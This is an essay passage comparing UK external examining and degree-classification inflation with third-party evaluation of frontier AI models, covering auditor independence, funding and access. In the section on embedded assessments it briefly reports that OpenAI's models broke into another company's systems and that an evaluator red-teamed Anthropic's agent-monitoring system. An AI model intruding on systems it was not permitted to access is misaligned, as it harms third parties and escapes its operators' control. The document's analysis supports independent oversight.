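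Common drift is easier to measure this way than through an annual visit, because all departments in a subject could pool their results. With the marking error assumed earlier, a drift of 3 marks would show clearly over 50 scripts, more than an examiner usually sees from one assessment.

UKSCQA warns that a review of past marks has to allow for legitimate changes in knowledge and in what courses set out to assess. Markers today might give a computing project from 2012 a low mark because it looks thin next to work done with better tools, which would hide the leniency that re-marking was meant to find. Essays on topics that have changed little would make better anchors.

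Pflanz proposes a different anchor, a common test for a sample of final-year students in the same subject at several universities. England already has a similar test for schools, the National Reference Test. Each year a sample of 16-year-olds answer largely unchanged questions in English and mathematics, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, can use the results when setting grade standards for the national exams. A common university test would be much easier to design for physics than for history, where two good courses may cover different centuries. Students with nothing at stake may not try hard, but this matters less for measuring a trend if their effort stays about the same from year to year.

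AI evaluators have a better anchor than either of these. A developer can keep an exact copy of an old model and give it this year's test, which no department can do with the class of 2011. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every model it had publicly released. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

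Suppose a 2025 model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks when it came out, and a new model solves 70%. An evaluator who reruns the old model with today's tools might find that it now solves 52%. Better tools would then account for 12 points of the apparent 30-point gain, and the new model for the other 18. The rerun would also show that the old model was more capable than anyone knew at its release. METR did something similar in January 2026, when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested some older models on the larger set.

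A developer can also use retained models to test a policy. When it revises its thresholds, it could apply the new rules to its earlier models and publish the decisions those rules would have produced. If a model that needed strong safeguards under the 2025 rules would not need them under the 2026 rules, the standard has become looser. The developer may have a good reason, since the early thresholds were guesses and some were probably too strict. But it would have to give that reason for a named model, and it is harder to be vague about a named model than about a change of wording.

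An evaluator can also link an old test to its replacement by running the same models on both. Each link adds some error, and the errors build up. If each link is uncertain by 3 percentage points and the errors are independent, a chain of four links is uncertain by 3 times the square root of 4, or 6 points. With a new test every six months, four links cover only two years. Returning to the original test occasionally would shorten the chain, but only while current models still fail some of it and haven't learned the answers.

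## What the examiner is asked to judge, and what is left out

Universities ask external examiners a lot about marking and much less about the rules that turn marks into degrees. An examiner could know exactly what a first should look like and still approve a department that awarded firsts too easily, if the fault lay in something she wasn't asked to check. Examiners also disagree about which parts of assessment they should judge.

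### Standards, procedures and advice

An external examiner reviewing a history essay that a department has given 68 might ask whether other universities would give it the same mark, which is a check on attainment. She checks process if she asks whether a second lecturer sampled the marking and whether everyone used the published criteria. If she tells the department that the question was too broad and suggests a better one for next year, she is giving advice, which universities call being a "critical friend".

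QAA's 2022 review found that universities often define the external examiner's role ambiguously. According to Stott, examiners were unsure whether to audit processes, assess standards or help to improve the course. Universities particularly valued examiners as critical friends, because course teams don't always get that kind of challenge from anyone else. In the Higher Education Academy's survey, 43% of examiners but only 13% of quality officers thought the job had become largely process checking. Perhaps the officers were thinking of the policy, which mentions standards, while the examiners were thinking of the form they fill in.

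A more recent survey comes from Ireland, which inherited the system from Britain. O'Sullivan, Uí Chonnachtaigh and Irfan (2024), in *ExPeRA*, surveyed external examiners and course leaders at eight Irish universities, mostly in the summer of 2023. They got 773 usable responses, from about a quarter of the people invited. Of these, 460 came from external examiners, 203 from academics who run courses or modules, and 110 from people who do both. Respondents rated the importance of 13 tasks an examiner might do.

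Respondents most often rated assuring academic standards as important (93%). Fewer said the same of judging whether assessment procedures are valid, reliable, fair and consistent (65%), or of verifying that the university has followed its own quality procedures (54%). They disagreed most about resolving students' complaints, which 35% said was not part of the job and 53% gave at least some importance.

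The British survey question was about what the role had become, and the Irish one was about what matters in it, so the Irish results may be less reassuring than they look beside the British ones. An examiner can believe that standards matter most and still spend her visit checking paperwork, as some of Bloxham and Price's interviewees felt obliged to do.

The 93% figure also leaves open whose standards the examiner should assure. Ireland has no subject benchmark statements like the UK's, and 46% of the examiners who responded worked in England, Scotland or Wales. O'Sullivan and colleagues think it likely that British examiners bring their own system's standards. All eight of the universities' policies mention assuring standards but also describe the examiner as an adviser who supports the internal markers, so they don't fully settle what the role is.

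Examiners have moved towards checking process partly because students now complete many smaller assessments throughout the year. When a degree depended on a few final exams, an outsider could read many of the scripts closely and even act as a third marker. The Irish report cites Lewis's 2010 account of how the shift to smaller assessments turned the examiner from a moderator of marks into someone who validates the department's own marking.

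The 13 tasks in the Irish survey include checking that the distribution of degree classes is appropriate, but not checking the rules that produce that distribution.

### Six sound marks

A student takes six modules of equal size and gets 74, 72, 71, 70, 66 and 58. If these are the only marks that count, her average is 411/6, or 68.5, and she gets an upper second. If the university changes its degree algorithm to ignore each student's lowest mark, her average becomes 353/5, or 70.6, and she gets a first.

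Her work is the same in both cases. The external examiners could have read a sample from every module and correctly found the marking fair, and the change would have given them no reason to say anything different. In its 2025 report on algorithms, the Office for Students accepts that examiners provide assurance about standards in individual modules, but says this doesn't guarantee that the final class reflects what a student achieved across the course. An examiner's approval of results under the old rules also reveals little about results under new ones.

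Dropping a student's lowest mark raises her average more when her marks vary more. If they vary around her average with a standard deviation of 5, ignoring the lowest of six adds about 1.3 marks to the average, and ignoring the lowest of twelve adds about 0.7. Averages rise nationally by about a fifth of a mark a year, so a university could match six years' rise by changing its rules to ignore the lowest of six marks.

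Some universities also calculate each student's degree class in two or more ways and award the best result. The table shows two students' results under two common rules.

| Average in second year, then final year | Both years count equally | Final year counts double | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57, then 62 | 59.5, lower second | 60.3, upper second | Upper second |
| 63, then 58 | 60.5, upper second | 59.7, lower second | Upper second |

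Each rule alone produces one upper second, and using both produces two. A university could reasonably give the final year more weight, because students should improve, or treat all their work equally. But a university that uses whichever rule gives each student the better result hasn't chosen between them. The OfS calls this practice inherently inflationary because adding a second algorithm in this way can raise a student's class but never lower it. It says the same of ignoring the lowest marks.

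The Office for Students cites a 2017 survey of 112 institutions in which 25 ignored some of students' lowest marks. Eight used more than one algorithm as standard and commonly gave students the higher result.

Universities may ignore low marks to let students risk a difficult module and to protect them from a single unusually bad result. According to the Office for Students' *Regulating student awards*, universities have also defended the practice in discussions with the regulator as a remedy for capped marks. When a student fails an assessment and passes the resit, the university may limit the new mark, however good the work. Students from some under-represented groups have a disproportionate number of capped marks.

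Suppose a student gets 64, 63, 62, 61 and 60 in five modules and fails the sixth. She earns 62 in the resit, but the university caps the mark at 40. Her average is then 58.3, a lower second. If the university ignores the capped mark, her average is 62.0, an upper second. She would have got the same average if the resit had counted in full, so in her case ignoring the capped mark gives a more accurate result than including it.

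It does so only because the cap had made her result less accurate. A university could fix that by changing the cap, without ignoring a 58 that another student fairly earned. The OfS suggests that universities can get the same benefits by letting students take risks in work that doesn't count towards the degree, stopping them from discounting core modules, and dealing with illness through a separate procedure.

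External examiners are in a poor position to raise any of this. In QAA's 2022 research, only about a third of them had been asked by a university to comment on its degree algorithm, and quality staff tended to think this was not the examiners' role. That view is partly reasonable, because an algorithm often covers the whole university, and a chemist who examines one course has no special knowledge of how historians' second-year marks should count. But the external examiner may be the only outsider at the board when it confirms the degree classes. The board could at least tell her how many students would have got a different class under the previous rules. The university already has the marks, so this would take very little work.

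Stott argues that if examiners don't look at degree algorithms, reviewing external examining in response to grade inflation is like "changing the curtains because the roof is leaking". This is a fair defence of external examining where algorithms cause the inflation, but not where lenient marking does, because examiners are there to notice lenient marking.

### St Mary's, West London and Teesside

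In September 2022 the OfS opened investigations into three universities. Kernohan writes that it chose universities where the unexplained share of top degrees had risen surprisingly quickly in a single year. The OfS published its findings in November 2025.

The University of West London introduced a new approach to classifying degrees in 2015-16, and St Mary's University, Twickenham, did so in 2016-17. Each university replaced its approach in 2021-22 after identifying a risk of grade inflation. The OfS found that both had breached condition B4, which requires degrees to be credible both when awarded and in comparison with earlier ones. It took no further action because they had already corrected the problem.

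Teesside University had used three algorithms over about a decade. By Kernohan's account, the OfS applied all three to one cohort of students and found no statistically significant difference in the share of top degrees. It did not find a breach.

The Office for Students (OfS) nevertheless judged all three universities to be at increased risk of a future breach. All three still ignored some of students' lowest marks, and one also awarded the best result from several algorithms. According to *OfS reports on the potentially inflationary effect of degree classification algorithms*, each university agreed to test the classes it awards against students' actual attainment and to consider whether its rules need to change. The calibration exercise described earlier is one way to run such a test. The OfS said it was not questioning any graduate's degree.

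The published accounts hardly mention external examiners, and neither the regulator's report on the lessons of the three cases nor Kernohan's article describes one objecting to an algorithm. Stott says that St Mary's reviewed its rules in 2021 in response to national guidance on algorithm design, which QAA had helped to produce. She runs QAA, so she has an interest in saying this, but her account is plausible. The approaches the OfS objects to had lasted five years at one university and six at the other, and people inside the universities seem to have ended them.

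Degree algorithms, like marking, can cause standards to drift across universities together. In the Higher Education Academy's 2015 survey, about half of the quality officers who could answer said their institution had changed its algorithm in the previous five years to avoid disadvantaging its students compared with those at similar institutions. The Office for Students found signs of the same reasoning in its investigations. It warns that universities matching one another's proportions of top degrees could produce an inflationary spiral, even if marking doesn't change.

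### The case against the regulator

Kernohan disputes the findings that the two universities breached condition B4 in the past. The current version of the condition took effect in May 2022, after both had replaced their algorithms, so he thinks they cannot have breached it. The OfS reasons that the old algorithms would have produced more top degrees after that date. Kernohan accepts that a few students may have received results under the old approach since then, because the universities had already told them how their degrees would be calculated. The OfS imposed no penalty, so it makes little difference who is right.

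Kernohan has a stronger complaint about fairness. Before November 2025, the OfS's advice on algorithms amounted to one paragraph, and it concedes that it had not previously published its views. It then named three universities as being at increased risk because of practices that it believes are common elsewhere. It did so in a report, without consulting on a new rule, although the law requires it to have regard to universities' autonomy. Kernohan is right that this is a poor way to introduce guidance, since universities could hardly have followed it before it was published.

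His reading of the Teesside result, that it shows no evidence of artificial grade inflation, is less convincing. Comparing three algorithms only shows whether it mattered which of them the university used. If all three ignored the lowest marks, the comparison would not show the effect of ignoring them.

The regulator has since softened its position a little. In May 2026 it said that it had not banned either practice, though it considers both high-risk. It asked universities that planned to continue either practice after the start of September 2026 to say so by the end of July. Universities could also report that they wanted to change their rules but could not do so in time because of consumer law or their contracts with students.

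None of these objections changes the fact that a student with the same six marks gets a better degree under one rule than the other. But the OfS draws a conclusion about external examining that doesn't follow. It points out that it does not require universities to use external examiners, and sees "a significant opportunity" to revise their checks and reduce costs. If examiners miss the algorithm because nobody asks them about it, asking them is at least as sensible as doing without them.

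### Who did the work?

An assessment is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If an AI model wrote a student's essay, the mark can be correct for the essay but measure almost nothing about the student. This is true even if the external examiner agrees with the lecturer's mark of 72 and the algorithm that turns marks into a degree class is faultless.

The OfS and Advance HE published a study of AI in higher education on 11 November 2026. It draws on the views of more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives (McVitty, 2026, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*). Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) summarise the findings for both organisations in *Making AI work for students*. They report that many courses have found new ways to make their most important assessments robust, but that students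 can complete other assessments with AI without demonstrating "the knowledge and skills being assessed".

The researchers mostly talked to people in round tables, workshops and interviews, so the study can't show how many assessments are vulnerable. Fleming and Harrison-Graves also cite a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI for assessed work. That figure would include a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theory as well as one who submits the chatbot's essay, so it doesn't measure cheating. But some students in the study felt pressure to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade. Many were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell human work from AI work.

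McVitty reports that the study regards relying on software to detect AI writing as a dead end. The guidance published with the study assumes that secure or closed assessment will usually work best. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes the guidance as urging universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams. The University of Bath uses a "two lane model", in which every assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free setting or is set on the assumption that students will use AI. McVitty finds the advice hard to dispute but of limited help to universities, which are short of money and need to know how to redesign their courses more than they need to be told to do so.

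An external examiner cannot tell from a finished essay who wrote it, but she may have more influence before the students start. At Exeter, for example, she reviews the planned format of coursework. The format now matters more than the question because it determines whether anyone watches the students work.

The examiner could also ask to see marks for supervised and unsupervised work side by side. Suppose a course's students averaged 62 in exams and 64 in coursework in 2021, then 61 in exams and 71 in coursework in 2026. Every mark could be right for the work, but the coursework would probably no longer be measuring what it used to. She would not discover this by reading only a sample of the essays, because she would see good essays with good marks. Better teaching of essay-writing could also widen the gap, so she would have to ask why it had grown.

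Moving back to exams would reverse the effect of coursework on grades, so the share of firsts could fall without markers becoming stricter. A closed-book exam may also be less valid than a project in which students use AI openly, if the course is meant to teach them to analyse data with the tools they will use at work.

### Two weeks with a model

AI evaluators can also do three different jobs. They can measure a model's capabilities, check whether the developer followed its own safety policy, or advise the developer on its safeguards. A statement that "outside experts tested the model" could refer to any of these jobs.

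Even an evaluator with a clear job may see very little of what matters. For example, it might get two weeks with a model before release and only be able to send prompts and read the answers. It might find that the model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks and that the safeguards let through 3 harmful requests in 100. The developer might then train the model a little more, replace the filter that screens users' requests, add a tool for running code, and release it. Meanwhile, the company's engineers might have been using a version with no filter for two months. Both numbers can be accurate for the version tested without applying to the versions that the public and the engineers are using.

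Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, in which people treat a test of one part as if it established the risk of the whole. They argue that risk comes from the combination of digital systems, computing hardware and how a company governs itself, and that a model can do harm without leaving the company. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security such as the theft of a model, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Two weeks of sending prompts could provide some evidence about misuse and unintended behaviour, but almost none about whether someone could steal the model.

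A finding about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the system, whereas a degree class describes work the student has already done. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. In the example, the figure of 3 in 100 would lapse on the day the developer replaced the filter. Brundage and colleagues would also combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident and automated monitoring of the live system.

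Developers can deal with part of this in the system card. Next to an outside evaluator's result, they could give the version tested, the dates, the kind of access, anything the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and what changed between the test and the release. A reader of the imaginary card above would then know that the filter was new and that no outsider had tested it.

### Four levels of assurance

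A fuller system card would still be the developer's own account. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | Best current practice; proposed starting point for frontier AI generally |
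| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Still fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks; at AAL-4, whether the company is seriously deceiving the auditor | Not yet feasible |

An evaluator who can only send prompts generally falls short even of AAL-1. Auditors would also need access to some combination of the model's internal workings, the training process, the company's staff, and records of its decisions and use of computing power. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive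 to share directly.

Different questions need different kinds of access. To find out whether customers are using the model that the evaluator tested, an auditor would need release records and a way to check the live service. To find out how engineers use a model internally, she would need usage logs and interviews. More time with the model would answer neither question, so an evaluator offered six weeks instead of two might do better to ask for the company's records.

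An external examiner has one advantage over most AI evaluators because she attends the meeting that confirms the results. But like them, she relies on the institution she is checking for most of her information, and attending the meeting doesn't help much if nobody explains the degree algorithm to her.

### The rule behind the release decision

Developers also need a rule for turning test results into a decision. Suppose a company tests a model on six kinds of hacking task, and it solves 62%, 41%, 38%, 35%, 30% and 22% of them. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, but has no rule for combining the six scores. The model doesn't need stronger safeguards if the company uses the average, which is 38%, but does if a single score above 50% is enough. Excluding the 62% as an outlier would lower the average to 33%.

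An outside evaluator could rerun all six tests and confirm every score without learning which rule the company used. The degree example has the same gap, but the choice between rules is easier here. Averaging suits degrees because a good historian can have one weak module, but it works poorly for dangerous capabilities because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the one thing it does well.

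The company should therefore write down the rule and show it to the evaluator before anyone runs the tests. An auditor with access to the company's records could then check whether the company applied that rule or changed it after the scores came in.

Validity is a separate problem, because all six tests might be textbook exercises that don't resemble a real attack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria, not just validate the company's. An auditor could then replace some of the exercises with attacks on a realistic copy of a corporate network and see whether the scores drop.

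## Who appoints and pays the examiner

An auditor who can choose her own tests may still go easy on a company that could decide not to rehire her. She has structural independence if the organisation she is checking does not control her selection, pay, reappointment or dismissal. UK universities control all four for the external examiners of their own degrees.

Universities' own rules limit how they can use these powers. For instance, the rules cap an examiner's term, so she has little to gain from pleasing the department in the hope of renewal. But the department nominates her successor, and if it prefers undemanding examiners, it can choose a series of them despite the cap.

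### What £524 buys

Edge Hill pays an external examiner £524 a year. If she were dropped for being difficult after the first of her four years, she would lose £1,572. A senior lecturer earns many times that each year from her own university, so she is unlikely to approve unsound marks to keep the fee.

The low fee also gives her little reason to check closely. If she spends Edge Hill's 15 hours of reading time on six modules, with 15 pieces from each, she has ten minutes per piece. That is enough to see whether a mark of 64 is plausible, but not to mark a long essay properly from scratch. If she suspects that one module is marked too generously and spends 15 hours checking, on top of the usual 30, her pay falls to about £11.60 an hour, which is below the legal minimum for an adult employee. She gains nothing from the extra work and ends up in an argument with the department.

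The Higher Education Academy found in 2015 that a substantial minority of external examiners said their own universities had not recognised this work or agreed time for it. The examiners and quality officers it consulted wanted higher and more equal fees. Higher fees would probably lead examiners to read more carefully. But if the examined university pays them, the examiner has more to lose by offending it, so it would be safer for the money to come from elsewhere.

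### "Not to rock the boat"

In the same review, 13% of examiners (about 78 people, if all 602 answered the question) said they had experienced pressure "not to rock the boat". Many of the examiners had held several posts, so the risk in any one post would be lower. For someone who had held three posts, a 13% chance of ever experiencing pressure is about 4.5% per post, if the risk is the same each time.

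This result is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether the university's power over examiners affects their reports. A department that picks someone it expects to agree has no need to pressure her, and she can truthfully say she never felt any pressure. Another examiner might soften a criticism to stay on good terms with the department and think of it as tact. On the other hand, some of the 13% who felt pressure may have ignored it and reported the problem anyway. The survey also had no comparison group, because universities appoint nearly all UK examiners in the same way.

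A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would compare the examiner's judgements with those of a second examiner whom the university had not chosen, and who read the same scripts without seeing the marks or the first examiner's comments. Any two examiners will often disagree, but comparing them over hundreds of scripts would show whether the examiners universities choose are generally more lenient.

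### Pools, corps and professional bodies

The Dearing report's national pool would have required universities to choose their examiners from a UK-wide list of academics recognised by QAA. That might have kept out people who didn't understand the job, but each university would still have chosen the examiners it preferred from the list and paid them.

A national body that assigned and paid examiners would remove both powers. Some participants in the Higher Education Academy's review suggested such a body, and some wanted a more independent appointment process. They also wanted help finding examiners, which a national body could provide.

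In Denmark, external examiners belong to national corps organised by subject, and the academics who chair each corps allocate examiners to exams. Danish examiners also grade students' work together with the teacher, so they have much more influence on individual results than British examiners do. The university still pays for the examining. Because the chairs allocate examiners, a department has less power to pick a lenient one, but members of a corps may still apply different standards.

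In law, nursing or engineering, a professional body could appoint the examiners. It would have a reason to be strict, since employers and the public blame the profession for incompetent graduates. It might also be too strict, because existing members benefit if fewer people qualify. History and philosophy have no such body with power over their degrees.

UK reviews have nevertheless kept the existing system. The Higher Education Academy notes that sector reports since 1994 have consistently upheld the value of external examining and asked only for improvements. A national body that appointed examiners would reduce universities' control over their own degrees. Suitable examiners are also already in short supply, and a department knows better than a national body which specialists it needs. The people consulted in 2015 preferred strengthening the system within each subject to replacing it with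 an inspectorate or a common curriculum.

Most of those people worked within the system, and they rejected something much larger than a change in who appoints examiners. A national office could assign a chemist to a chemistry department without inspecting the department or telling it what to teach. The shortage of examiners is a stronger objection, because an office that pays £524 will have trouble finding people to assign.

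### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Much better evidence on appointment and payment comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. In Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling requires factories with a high potential to pollute to commission an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

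The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

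Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
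2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

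Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked some of the factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported 73% of readings for particulate pollution as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% as above it. The engineers found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors seem to have made up numbers just low enough to pass.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings at these factories were within the limits, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new arrangements cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%.

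Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, which therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

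### Which change did the work?

This experiment doesn't quite prove that companies shouldn't choose or pay their own auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. It also didn't work just by making auditors better off, since a firm with more money could have used it to measure properly at all its factories.

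Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time. Backchecks may also have helped. Auditors who had recently had a client backchecked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

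The experiment produced no comparable estimate for random assignment or central payment, the two changes that gave auditors structural independence. The only evidence for them is the evidence for the whole package, while the changes that checked and rewarded accuracy also have some evidence of their own.

Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that the parts depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency gets more work, even if someone occasionally checks her figures. If an outside body assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors will go on inventing numbers. If the fee is generous but no one checks the figures, an auditor can still take a bribe.

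Duflo and colleagues cite other evidence that payment matters, from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but it is more direct evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat results.

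Unlike Gujarat's auditors, external examiners don't compete on price, and few would notice losing the fee, so the Gujarat result is weak evidence that British examiners soften their reports. It is stronger evidence against relying on certification and term limits to make a checker independent, because Gujarat had both and most of the false reports still went through.

Universities would find backchecks harder to copy, because two historians can read the same essay and disagree by a degree class, while two engineers sampling the same pipe can expect similar numbers. If a university paid a bonus to examiners who agreed with a second reader, the examiners would try to guess the second reader's judgement. A second reading could still show which examiners were lenient on average, but it would be a poor basis for pay.

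### Who pays for AI evaluations

AI developers have more choice than Gujarati factories did, because mostly no one requires them to have an outside test. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", and each member decides when an assessment is appropriate.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outside organisations, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some get money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

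The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses evaluators that nobody names. It also counts a quick run of a public benchmark the same as weeks of work by a specialist team, so the 68% figure doesn't measure the developers' share of the effort or of the useful evidence. Concentrated funding doesn't prove bias either. To show bias, someone would have to compare results on the same model from evaluators who take developers' money and evaluators who don't.

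An evaluator can refuse funding from the companies whose models it evaluates. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on foundations, individual donors and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which shows that a leading evaluator can raise large sums from other sources, though few others are likely to match it.

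METR uses a significant amount of free access to companies' models, which is also a form of dependence. Even an evaluator that no developer pays can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. A developer that dislikes one report can invite a different evaluator next time. For an organisation whose purpose is to test the newest models, losing access could do more harm than losing a fee.

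The newest arrangements leave this power with the developer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early examples. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. Later, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. This access let evaluators see far more than they could by sending prompts. But an evaluator with greater access still isn't structurally independent if the company can choose her and end the arrangement.

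New laws that make audits compulsory may not change this either, because Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. Charnock and colleagues quote wording that requires the developer to "retain a third party", so the developer hires its own auditor.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Outside evaluators have written rules for themselves in AEF-1, a standard from their group, the AI Evaluator Forum. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the standard covers independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, also helped to write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

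SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes nothing, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts money that depends on the results. It lets no developer control its research, and it chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It shows the developer the report before publication so the company can identify confidential business information, but the company can't have a finding removed for being unfavourable. If information has to be removed, SecureBio says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

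The evaluator also says publicly when it had too little access to judge a risk. This rule is particularly useful because a developer could otherwise get a clean report by showing the evaluator very little.

These are good rules, and they protect the content of the report more than most universities' terms for external examiners do. But they apply mainly after the evaluator has been hired. Even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings, those findings can still affect whom the developer hires next year. An evaluator could follow every rule that SecureBio describes and still know that the developer could switch to a competitor who was less likely to cause trouble.

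The European Union may add its own requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be under its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Qualification rules, like the Dearing pool, determine who may do the work, but somebody still has to choose among those who qualify.

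### A common fund

Two proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $25 million a year for a company spending $50 billion. A non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different company after a set period.

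The proposed fund would be voluntary, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would be asked to start it. This would be quick to set up, but a company that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop contributing.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes making payment compulsory by law. The money would go to a fund administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern. Evaluators would bid for an assessment by submitting a test plan, and a committee would choose among the qualified bids, judging competence before comparing prices. The developer could object with evidence of a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. A separate body would license the evaluators and review their work. All four authors belong to a foundation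 for independent AI evaluation, a field that would gain from such a fund, but the case for the fund doesn't depend on their affiliation.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Routine second check on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK external examining | The university | The university | None |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Very little |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Repeat measurements of 20% |
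| Most outside AI evaluation | The developer | Developers, donors or governments | None |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | A fund's committee | Developers, through a compulsory fund | Money set aside for replication |

Duflo and colleagues paid more for accuracy, while Kalkar and colleagues would pay an evaluator for reaching agreed stages of the work and following her plan, with nothing extra for finding more failures. The second rule is probably safer for AI, because a bonus for matching a second evaluator would penalize one who got a higher score by building better tools. But an evaluator can follow a weak plan perfectly, so the committee would have to reject plans unlikely to find much.

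The fund could still copy Gujarat's backchecks. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, or score the same stored transcripts. The share checked would need to be larger than in Gujarat, because AI evaluators do far fewer assessments. If each job has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor with ten jobs a year has an 89% chance of at least one check, but an auditor with three has only a 49% chance.

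### Cost, expertise and security

Delay is a bigger problem than the fee, since $25 million is little to a company spending $50 billion. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a new round of bids for each release could take up much of that time. The fund could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year or two, with the contract agreed in advance. That would give the evaluator time to learn how the company works, but the drawback is a closer relationship between the two.

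The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Duflo and colleagues could assign auditors at random because dozens of certified firms could all take the same measurements. If only two organisations can properly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a random draw between them does little. The developer will know both, and a strict rotation would sometimes send the weaker team to the more dangerous model. The fund would still prevent the developer from dropping a team that had criticised it. Kalkar and colleagues would also spend part of the money on training and new entrants.

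Developers also have secrets to protect. An evaluator working inside a company may see valuable research unrelated to her assessment, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably refuse to let a stranger chosen by a fund work in its offices.

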